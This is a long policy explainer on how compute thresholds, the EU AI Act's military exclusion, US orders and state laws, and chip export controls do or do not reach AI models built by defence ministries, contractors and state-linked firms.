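# Government and military AI development outside civilian compute rules

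## How compute rules work and who counts as a state developer

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the term also covers the chips that supply it. Since 2022, governments have based a growing share of their AI rules on compute. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the European Union (EU) places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of compute to train. Lawmakers wrote these rules mostly for companies. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and government laboratories also build AI models, sometimes on state-owned computers, and the rules cover this work only partly or not at all.

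During training, a computer uses a large body of data to adjust a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) compares two common ones. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Executive Order 14110, a US order of October 2023 that the next president revoked in January 2025, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP.

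### Why regulators count compute

A regulator who waits to test a finished model may act too late, because the developer already has it and a thief can copy it. Compute gives an earlier signal because developers can estimate it before the run begins, from the model's design and the size of the training data. Heim and Koessler point out that developers have their own reasons to estimate it carefully, since a large run costs millions of dollars. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates that developers can be confident of the figure between a few days and two weeks before training starts. By then the developer has fixed the configuration and committed the chips.

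Unlike data and algorithms, chips are also physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make them convenient to regulate: outsiders can detect a large cluster by its size and power draw, its owner can shut other people out of it, anyone with access can count the chips, and very few firms make them. According to the paper's figures, which date from 2020 to 2023, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, the Dutch firm ASML was the sole maker of the lithography machines TSMC relied on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. A government with leverage over those few firms can influence who is able to assemble a large cluster.

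Compute is a crude measure of danger. More training compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, which tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. Heim and Koessler concede that none of these links is tight, so they want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer testing.

The links are weaker still for military AI. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, cite the Ukrainian military, which runs models with only millions of parameters on small computers roughly 14 times less powerful than a single Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. Their objection counts against using compute to measure how dangerous a weapon is, but much less against using it to find the most capable general models, which is what Heim and Koessler use it for. A state programme can therefore escape notice because it uses little compute, or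 because the law does not apply to it, however much it uses.

### Two formulas

One way of estimating training compute starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards, hence the factor of six. In guidelines for model providers, the European Commission (2025) calculates the training compute for a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens: 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12 ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This is just below 10^23 FLOP, the level that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as a guide to whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose.

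Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues compared this estimate with a much more detailed count, which came to 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the formula was only about 6% too low.

The alternative starts from the machines:

cluster output = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

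Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it sustains in a real training run. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models, and 35% is a reasonable working value. Nvidia's H100, which analysts commonly use as a yardstick, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second. A cluster of 1,000 H100s running for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, delivers 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 9 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, the cluster would take about eleven months to reach 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach 10^25 in 33 days and 10^26 in about eleven months. For clusters that mix several types of chip, analysts convert the total into "H100-equivalents" and do the same calculation.

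An outsider who knows how many chips a ministry has bought can use this formula to calculate the most computation the cluster could have performed. Only the owner knows the utilisation and how many weeks the cluster spent on training, weather forecasts or weapons simulations.

The result also depends on which compute the law counts. The Commission's guidelines include compute used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new data) and for generating private synthetic data, even samples the developer discards. They exclude compute used for failed experiments, safety tests and training any larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from. A model with a modest official count may therefore owe much of its ability to someone else's training run.

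### Four kinds of rule

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sorts the duties that existing and proposed laws place on AI companies into four groups: notifying the government before a large training run, providing information about physical security and cybersecurity, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing safety test results. Other rules govern the chips themselves through export licences, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews proposals for controls inside the hardware.

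| Kind of rule | What triggers it | Who must act | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that triggers duties | A general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP (EU) | The provider, who must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | The Commission's AI Office, from the provider's documents and its own evaluations |
| Reporting of training runs and clusters | A run above 10^26 FLOP, or a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s (US, until January 2025) | Developers, cluster owners and cloud providers | The federal government received the reports but had no independent measurement |
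| Export licence for chips | A chip above a set performance, on its way to a restricted destination | The exporter | The US Bureau of Industry and Security, before shipment |
| Control in hardware (proposed) | A meter on the chip reaches the amount that a licence allows | Chipmakers, who would build the meter, and owners, who would need the licence | A regulator or treaty body, by means of the chip |

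Compute rules are weakest on verification. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures and have no independent technical means of confirming them. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both a model-based and a cluster-based estimate, and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. But honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a company that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could report half of that and fall below the EU threshold without raising suspicion. A company that falsified both estimates consistently would also escape detection. The Commission accepts any estimate that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%.

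Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from the companies it supervises, evaluate their models, require them to recall a model from the market, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed other parts of the AI Act but kept the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The evaluation unit had only 36 people in the week before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

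Export licences provide a firmer check, since the exporter needs permission before the chips leave. Ansari notes that the controls offer no way to verify who uses the chips after the sale, or for what. The controls also change from one government to the next. Gupta and Reddie recount that in December 2025 the Trump administration authorised exports of H200-class chips to approved customers in China under a revenue-sharing arrangement. A meter inside the chip could in principle keep working after delivery, but Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to carry one.

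### How a state programme falls outside

A state's AI programme can fall outside these rules because the law excludes its purpose, because the rule applies to companies and not governments, or because no authority has power over the owner of the chips.

An exclusion by purpose depends on what the AI is for, so it can cover a private firm's work as well as a ministry's. The best-known example is Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which exempts AI exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports comparable exclusions across its sample. It leaves defence out of its counts because governments often regulate military AI through unpublished instruments, and outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished rule exists.

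A rule can also leave out the state without explicitly exempting it. Executive Order 14110, as Heim and Koessler describe it, required companies to report their large training runs, and the duties on Belfield's list also fall on companies. These duties would not cover a defence ministry that trains a model on its own machines, because it is not a company. This gap is easy to overlook because the rules need no exemption clause to create it.

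Even a rule that named governments would need someone to enforce it. Sastry and colleagues observe that whoever possesses a chip can generally decide who uses it. This makes compute governable as long as the possessor answers to a regulator, as a company does in the state where it operates. A state that already owns its chips answers to no higher authority, and its AI regulator belongs to the same government and may lack the clearance to enter a classified site. Ansari adds that the most readily available evidence of what a cluster has been doing, the billing and usage records of cloud providers, does not cover machines that an owner runs on its own premises. Export licences are a partial exception because they constrain a government that has to buy its chips abroad, at least until delivery. Researchers have proposed ways for states to verify one another's chips, but no treaty yet requires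 such verification.

These gaps overlap, so closing one may change little. Even if EU legislators deleted the military exclusion, inspectors would still need access to defence ministries' computing centres.

### State developers, contractors and state-linked companies

The number of gaps that apply depends on who trains the model. All three can apply at once to a state developer, which is a ministry, armed force, intelligence agency or government laboratory that trains or adapts AI models itself. One example is China's Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research institute. Its researchers helped adapt a Llama model for military use, in work that became public in 2024. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and modify its parameters.

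A contractor is a private company that builds or supplies AI for the state. For example, Palantir provides the US Department of Defense with the Maven Smart System for analysing battlefield data. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes national security contractors as firms that hold clearances, develop mission-critical systems and act as authorised vendors of the state. A rule that applies to companies covers a contractor's training runs, though an exclusion based on purpose may exempt them. Coverage is less clear when a company trains a model for civilian customers and later adapts it for an army, because the rule covers the original run but may not cover the military version.

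A state-linked company is a firm that a government owns, funds, directs or depends on so closely that its commercial status is in doubt. For example, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates chairs G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala owns shares in it. Rules for companies formally apply to such a firm, but its home regulator may have little freedom to enforce them.

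Regulators began counting compute partly because they feared models that help people build weapons or break into computer systems. Those dangers remain when a government owns the cluster. Which of them do compute-based rules fail to cover when a state develops the AI itself, and do the reasons for excluding state programmes justify that gap?

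## The EU AI Act's exclusion for military and national-security AI

The EU's exclusion for military and national-security AI is in Article 2(3) of the 2024 AI Act. The legislators' reasons for it are in Recital 24, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation of July 2026, changed many other provisions but did not change Article 2(3), as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

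Under the article, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whoever they entrust with the work. It also does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to systems that operate outside the EU but whose output is used inside it exclusively for those purposes. An American contractor could therefore use AI in Virginia to analyse satellite images for a European army without coming under the Act.

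### What the wording excludes

Most of the limits on the exclusion come from the word "exclusively". A system is outside the Act only "where and in so far" as its sale, deployment or use serves only the listed purposes. Navigation software for an army's drones is excluded. Translation software that a company markets to both armies and airports is not, so the company must make it comply with the Act. The army's use of that software is still excluded, because "in so far" separates the army's use from the company's sale. Recital 24, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces beside the article, lacks the word "exclusively" but also places a system with one excluded purpose and one civilian purpose within the Act.

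Under the phrase "with or without modification", an army's use of a civilian product is outside the Act whether or not the army adapts it. The words "in so far" in the article limit the exclusion to the military use, so a company cannot escape its duties by finding a single military customer. The last sentence of Recital 24, read alone, could suggest instead that military use removes the whole product from the law.

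The exclusion also applies "regardless of the type of entity" that carries out the activity. In its non-binding *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission concludes that the exclusion depends on the system's purpose, and that private operators working for a member state can benefit from it. An appointment system for a hospital open to the public is therefore not exempt merely because a defence ministry runs it.

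The Commission takes its definition of "national security" from the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The definition covers protecting "the essential functions of the State" and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism. The Court has held that road safety and the administration of justice fall outside it. Public security, which the Act does regulate, is much harder to separate from national security because EU law defines it by reference to nearly the same interests. The Court distinguishes the two by how serious and specific the threat is. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), by Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, points out that a developer cannot apply this test when it puts a product on sale, because no one yet knows which threats the product will be used against.

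Under Recital 24, a military system can also come back under the Act if someone uses it for another purpose, "temporarily or permanently", and that user must ensure that it complies. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles. Here the article supports the recital, since a system with a civilian use no longer serves exclusively military purposes.

### Systems, models and the compute threshold

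The military exclusion covers only AI systems, while the 10^25 FLOP threshold applies to general-purpose AI models. A model is the trained set of parameters, and a system is the working product that a developer builds around one or more models, with an interface and access to data and tools. The exclusions elsewhere in Article 2 for scientific research (Article 2(6)) and for development work before release (Article 2(8)) cover both systems and models.

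A defence ministry that trains a general-purpose model and keeps it to itself does not take on the duties tied to the compute threshold, even if the training run used a hundred times the threshold amount. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place such a model on the EU market, which Article 3 defines as supplying it for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for money or free of charge. The ministry supplies the model to nobody, so it would not have these duties even if the military exclusion were deleted.

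State ownership does not in itself exempt an AI system from the Act. Article 3(3) lists public authorities and agencies among the possible providers. The European Commission gives the example of an authority that builds its own system to predict fraud among people who receive household allowances. The authority puts the system into service by using it, and so takes on a provider's duties. The same applies to the EU's own bodies, including the police agency Europol and the border agency Frontex, as Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* notes.

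So the Act clearly covers a civilian authority's AI systems. It is less certain whether it also covers a general-purpose model that the authority trains and uses only internally, because "putting into service" triggers duties only for systems. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the same problem for AI companies, which often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, or never release them. The Act's explanatory Recital 97 supports both readings. Under one passage, the duties for models start once a model is on the market. Under another, a model counts as being on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

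Pistillo finds the argument for coverage more persuasive, because a model is of little use until someone connects it to data and tools. Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. On this reading, a tax authority that trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and used it to choose whom to audit would have to notify the Commission.

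The same argument works less well against a defence ministry. The ministry also builds its model into a system and puts that system into service, but if the system is exclusively military, the Act does not apply to it, so Recital 97 has no covered system to apply to. For national security work, the ministry could also invoke the general reservation at the start of Article 2(3), which is not limited to systems.

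### Five cases

Suppose a defence ministry trains a large model on its own computers and builds it into a system for planning military operations. The ministry would have no obligations under the Act, and the Commission would receive no filing about the training run. If the ministry later made the system available for flood relief, the Act would apply to the system for that purpose, because Recital 24 gives humanitarian use as an example of a use outside the exclusion.

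A company that sells one general-purpose model to both an army and a chain of hospitals has placed the model on the market and has all the usual duties, including those for systemic risk if the model exceeds the threshold. Only the army's use is outside the Act. The company could try to reduce its duties by creating a separate military product, and Vogiatzoglou expects suppliers who serve both markets to need at least two versions of their systems. She doubts that building systems purely for national security will be profitable. Splitting the product would also do little to avoid the compute threshold, because both versions share a model that is already on the market. Fine-tuning the military version could give the company new duties, depending partly on how much compute the fine-tuning uses.

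It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company trains only for the army. The sale is a commercial supply, and the military exclusion mentions only systems, so on a literal reading the company has the full duties of a model provider. The company would reply that the general reservation protects national security work whichever type of entity carries it out, and could add that it makes little sense to exempt a targeting system but regulate the model inside it. The company has the better argument from the law's purpose, but the wording favours its opponents, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

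If an army lends the police a system that recognises people in video footage, the system falls within the Act because police work is not an excluded purpose, and the police must ensure that it complies. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, think such a system would probably count as high-risk. It would then have to meet the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight and accuracy, and carry a CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity. They ask what would guarantee that this happens. The police would have to document the system, but the army that developed it never had to keep such documentation and may have classified what it has.

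A delay weakens the protection further. The July amendments postponed the high-risk duties for listed uses by 16 months, to December 2027, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Act's prohibitions already apply, including a ban, with exceptions, on police use of live facial recognition in public places. But police might claim that their use serves national security and is therefore excluded. The Court's definition of national security includes preventing terrorism, and the Act's definition of law enforcement includes preventing threats to public security, so a counter-terrorism unit could fit either. Tech Policy Press reports that human rights groups fear the prohibitions will be avoided in this way. The Commission wants the exclusions interpreted narrowly, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

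If the loaned system contains a general-purpose model that the army trained, Pistillo's interpretation of Recital 97 would place that model on the market when the police receive the system. The training run might then require notification under the compute threshold, even if the army had finished it in secret years earlier. An army would almost certainly refuse to notify on national security grounds, and the possibility of having to do so gives it a reason to lend the police only systems built on models that others trained.

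The remaining case is a public research centre that trains a general-purpose model and publishes it for anyone to download. Article 2(8) keeps the work outside the Act while the centre is developing the model. After publication, the centre could invoke the research exclusion in Article 2(6), but that covers only models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, and a model that any business can download does not easily fit that description. The open-source exclusion in Article 2(12) does not help either, because it covers only AI systems, not models.

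The centre's best argument is that it was not engaged in a commercial activity, but charging nothing is not enough to prove this. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, which Pistillo uses to interpret the term, non-profit organisations can carry out commercial activity, depending on how regularly they supply a product and what they intend. A centre that regularly publishes new versions for companies to build on is therefore likely to count as a provider. It keeps its duties even if an army downloads the model and adapts it for intelligence work, although the army acquires none.

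The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Commission gained powers to enforce them a year later, and those powers have the same limits. It can demand documents from the company that supplies the hospitals, and from the research centre if it is a provider. It cannot demand them from the defence ministry, which is not a provider of any model on the market.

### The legislators' reasons and the critics' objections

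Recital 24 of the AI Act justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The recital also cites the specific operational needs of national security work and the national rules that already govern it. For military AI, it describes public international law as the more appropriate framework, particularly for the use of lethal force.

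Dutch law supports the claim about national rules. Constantino and van der Linden describe a 2017 statute that requires the Dutch intelligence services to ensure the accuracy and quality of their data and to use trustworthy algorithmic models. These requirements resemble those in the AI Act, so applying the Act as well might add little. But the Dutch example cannot justify an exclusion for all 27 member states, because the exclusion also benefits governments whose intelligence services operate under weaker rules. Constantino and van der Linden would have preferred common standards for the whole EU.

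The appeal to international law is weaker for AI training. International humanitarian law, chiefly the Hague Regulations of 1907 and the Geneva Conventions of 1949 with their later protocols, protects civilians and prisoners and limits how armies fight. It suits the question of whether an AI system can tell soldiers from civilians, but it contains no duty to notify anyone of a large training run or to test a model for its ability to help build biological weapons. Constantino and van der Linden add that enforcement tends to come years after the violation, if at all. Even if humanitarian law is the right regime for the battlefield, it is no substitute for the compute threshold that applies to companies.

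Critics also dispute whether the treaty supports so broad an exclusion. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice considered national rules that required telecommunications companies to retain and process customers' data for security purposes. The Court rejected the governments' argument that national security put these rules beyond EU law. It held that a state's own security activities may be outside EU law, but that measures imposing obligations on private companies in a field that EU law regulates remain subject to it.

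The member states responded by seeking broader wording. Vogiatzoglou traces the exclusion to their 2021 proposal for a new regulation on privacy in electronic communications, which would have exempted both public and private actors. Nearly the same text entered the AI Act in the final stages of negotiation between the EU institutions. In her view, the exclusion arguably conflicts with the Court's interpretation of the treaties because it covers private firms. That interpretation ranks above the Act, so a future judgment could narrow the exclusion.

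That outcome is possible but far from certain. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned privacy rules that already applied to the companies. In the AI Act, the legislators decided not to regulate certain systems, and a legislature may generally regulate less than its powers allow. The judgment better supports Constantino and van der Linden's more modest claim that the treaty did not require the exclusion. If they are right, the legislators had more room to include contractors than Recital 24 implies, and leaving them out was a political choice.

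Civil society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Center for Democracy and Technology, worry mainly about surveillance. They fear that governments will stretch "national security" to cover matters such as border control, and the lack of a common definition across member states makes this easier. Data protection law is a partial remedy because it still applies where, for example, an intelligence service's AI system relies on personal data that private companies collected. It can protect people whose data a system processes, but it does not address dangers that come from a model's capabilities.

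Vogiatzoglou suspects the exclusion may matter less in practice than its breadth suggests, because security agencies often lack the money and skill to build AI without industry, and industry prefers products it can also sell to civilians. As long as this is true, most of the models that armies use will have been subject to the civilian rules at some point. It stops being true once a state can train a capable model itself or pay a company enough to build one for it alone.

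The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, faced the same choice when it drafted its Framework Convention on AI. According to Constantino and van der Linden, a December 2023 draft exempted only the protection of "essential" national security interests and required even exempt activities to respect international law, including human rights. The final convention also contains a national security exception, which Vogiatzoglou finds hard to justify because the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exception. But the final text does restate governments' existing obligations to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 2(3) of the AI Act attaches no comparable condition. The legislators did include one in Article 2(4), under which foreign authorities that cooperate with European police are exempt only if they provide adequate safeguards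 for people's fundamental rights.

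## How US orders, state laws and export controls treat government developers

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so no single clause exempts military AI from its compute rules. Federal orders, state statutes and export regulations each apply to different parties. Whether any of them covers a model that the Department of Defense trains for itself depends on who the rule applies to and what power its drafters had over a federal agency.

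### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), in October 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order set separate reporting duties for models and computing clusters, which applied to different groups.

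The order required only "companies" to report on "dual-use foundation models", which it defined as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's parameters and how it protected them, and hand over the results of its safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. At 35% utilisation, 1,000 H100s reach the biological threshold in a little over three days. An army's biodefence laboratory could therefore have crossed it with a modest cluster without having to report.

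The duty to report clusters was broader, applying to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. At 35% utilisation, such a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 33 days. The owner had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

A federal laboratory is arguably an "entity", but the rest of the order suggests that its drafters did not mean to include one. They defined "agency" separately but did not use that term in the duty to report clusters, and they assigned the government's own tasks to agencies or to named officials and bodies. The distinction is harder for the nuclear weapons laboratories, because private companies run them under contract. The operator of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, for instance,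 is a company that possesses the government's computers.

The order's reporting section applied more clearly to ordinary contractors. It had no exemption for military work, so a company that trained a large enough model for the Pentagon had to report it. But the order also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write safety testing guidelines that did not cover AI used as a component of a national security system, the legal category for information systems used in military, intelligence or related work. A contractor building that kind of AI would have had to report test results without official guidelines for the testing.

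The order called for a separate memorandum on military and intelligence AI within 270 days. The memorandum was to guide agencies in adopting AI and set risk-management practices for uses that might affect people's rights or safety. The order did not ask for the memorandum to include reports on training runs or clusters.

Although a president needs a statute to compel a company to report, Biden could simply have instructed the Pentagon to file such reports. There was a reasonable case for not sending details of classified programmes to a civilian department, since that would have given spies another target. A classified report to the White House would have carried less of that risk, but the order did not require one either. A separate presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, now covers military and intelligence AI.

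### The voluntary arrangements of 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The closest thing to a successor is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed officials to design a voluntary framework for AI developers to show the government a model before releasing it. The National Security Agency (NSA), a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency within the Pentagon, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

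The NSA bases its decision on a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities, and the order sets no compute threshold. In principle this suits military AI better than a count of FLOP, because a small model that is good at breaking into computers would qualify. However, the order does not tell any agency to submit its own models. Its only instruction to the Pentagon about the Pentagon's own systems is to prioritise their cyber defence. The 30 days also count back from a planned release, which a classified model may never have.

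According to the Congressional Research Service, the order expands voluntary national security oversight of advanced models but does not introduce formal licensing. Under section 3(c), nothing in the framework authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. A military agency can get early access to companies' most capable models under the order, but no civilian agency gains access to models that the military builds.

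The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) Trump signed the one-page document with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. According to the Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, the companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to receive the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the day's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common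 testing method.

Trump's signature on the AI accord does not commit any government developer. The accord concerns "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The quoted promises make no exception for government contracts, so a signatory that builds a model for the Pentagon should in principle let its auditor examine the controls on that model too. But an auditor without a security clearance could not examine a classified version, and a company that left that version out of the audit would break no law.

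Federal oversight has since moved closer to the security agencies. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, among its vice-chairs. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. He and Michael have the clearances to include government programmes in the assessment, but they are also senior officials of the organisations that would run them.

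The Force has called on AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The law firm also describes ten practices that NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published on 16 October for cases in which an AI agent does something significant that nobody told it to do during training or testing. The practices are voluntary for both companies and government laboratories, and would be equally useful to both.

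### State laws and federal agencies

Several states have passed binding laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. This revenue test suits companies better than defence ministries, which have budgets but hardly any revenue in the ordinary sense.

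Even a state law that explicitly covered the Pentagon ordinarily could not be enforced against it. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, and since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the Supreme Court has read this to bar states from controlling the federal government's operations. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court held that Maryland could not punish a federal postal driver for driving without a state licence. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), it held that Kentucky could not require federal installations, including army bases, to get state air pollution permits.

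States can regulate federal agencies if Congress clearly consents. Congress gave that consent for air pollution in 1977, a year after *Hancock*, when it required federal facilities to comply with state permit rules. It could do the same for AI, but if it wanted to regulate the Pentagon's models, it would probably write the rules itself.

Contractors have much less protection. A state may generally apply its laws to a company that sells to the federal government, as long as the law does not single out federal business. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a workers' compensation law because it applied only to people working for federal contractors at one nuclear site. SB 53 applies to frontier developers regardless of their customers, so selling to the Pentagon does not exempt OpenAI.

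Companies operate the weapons laboratories, but the federal government owns them, which limits state regulation. In *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federally owned facility performing a federal function is shielded from direct state regulation, even when a private contractor operates it, unless Congress clearly authorises that regulation. California could therefore regulate an AI company in San Francisco, but probably not a training run at the Livermore laboratory.

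SB 53 also has exceptions that protect federal interests. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and developers may redact what they publish to protect national security. If the Pentagon hires a company to adapt a model for offensive cyber operations, and the contract forbids the company to reveal that the model exists, the contract overrides any SB 53 requirement to publish a report on the model. The company keeps its duties for its civilian models, but a federal agency can narrow the state law's reach through the terms of its contracts.

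The Trump administration is trying to weaken the state laws further. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Congress has not passed a federal law to replace them. On 2 December 2026, Keith described the states as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

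The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would cover only developers who train models above 10^26 operations. In its original form, it would have barred states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two authors, proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump remains president, and the scope and timing of any law are uncertain, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unlike a state legislature, Congress could include federal agencies in the definition of a developer.

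### Export controls on chips

Export controls apply to chips that leave the United States, to later transfers between foreign owners, and in some cases to chips made abroad with American technology. When Nvidia sells chips to the Pentagon for a data centre in Virginia, nothing is exported, so it needs no licence. The controls therefore do not limit how much compute the US government can accumulate at home.

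Export controls barely limit what the US government can use abroad. The main exception for government end users, License Exception GOV, lets federal agencies send controlled goods overseas for their own official use, for example to a military base. Parts of the exception also cover cooperating foreign governments, though the chip rules limit its use for advanced chips. Close allies seldom need it, because selling chips to the German or Japanese army does not usually require a licence.

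The restrictions on other countries have changed repeatedly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, introduced controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences to export advanced chips worldwide, with generous exemptions for close allies and caps on sales to most other countries. It also would have controlled exports of the parameters of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

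BIS formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026, when a new interim rule took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule restores the earlier licence requirements for three groups of countries, one of them made up of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips sent there might be diverted. Buyers headquartered in the United States can qualify for an exclusion in these five countries. An American cloud company in Brazil may therefore be able to import chips without a licence, while a supplier to Brazil's defence ministry would ordinarily need one.

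The most novel part of the rule concerns rented compute. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. At 35% utilisation, 750 H100s would take more than 14 months to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the export rule applies at a much smaller scale than the laws on frontier models.

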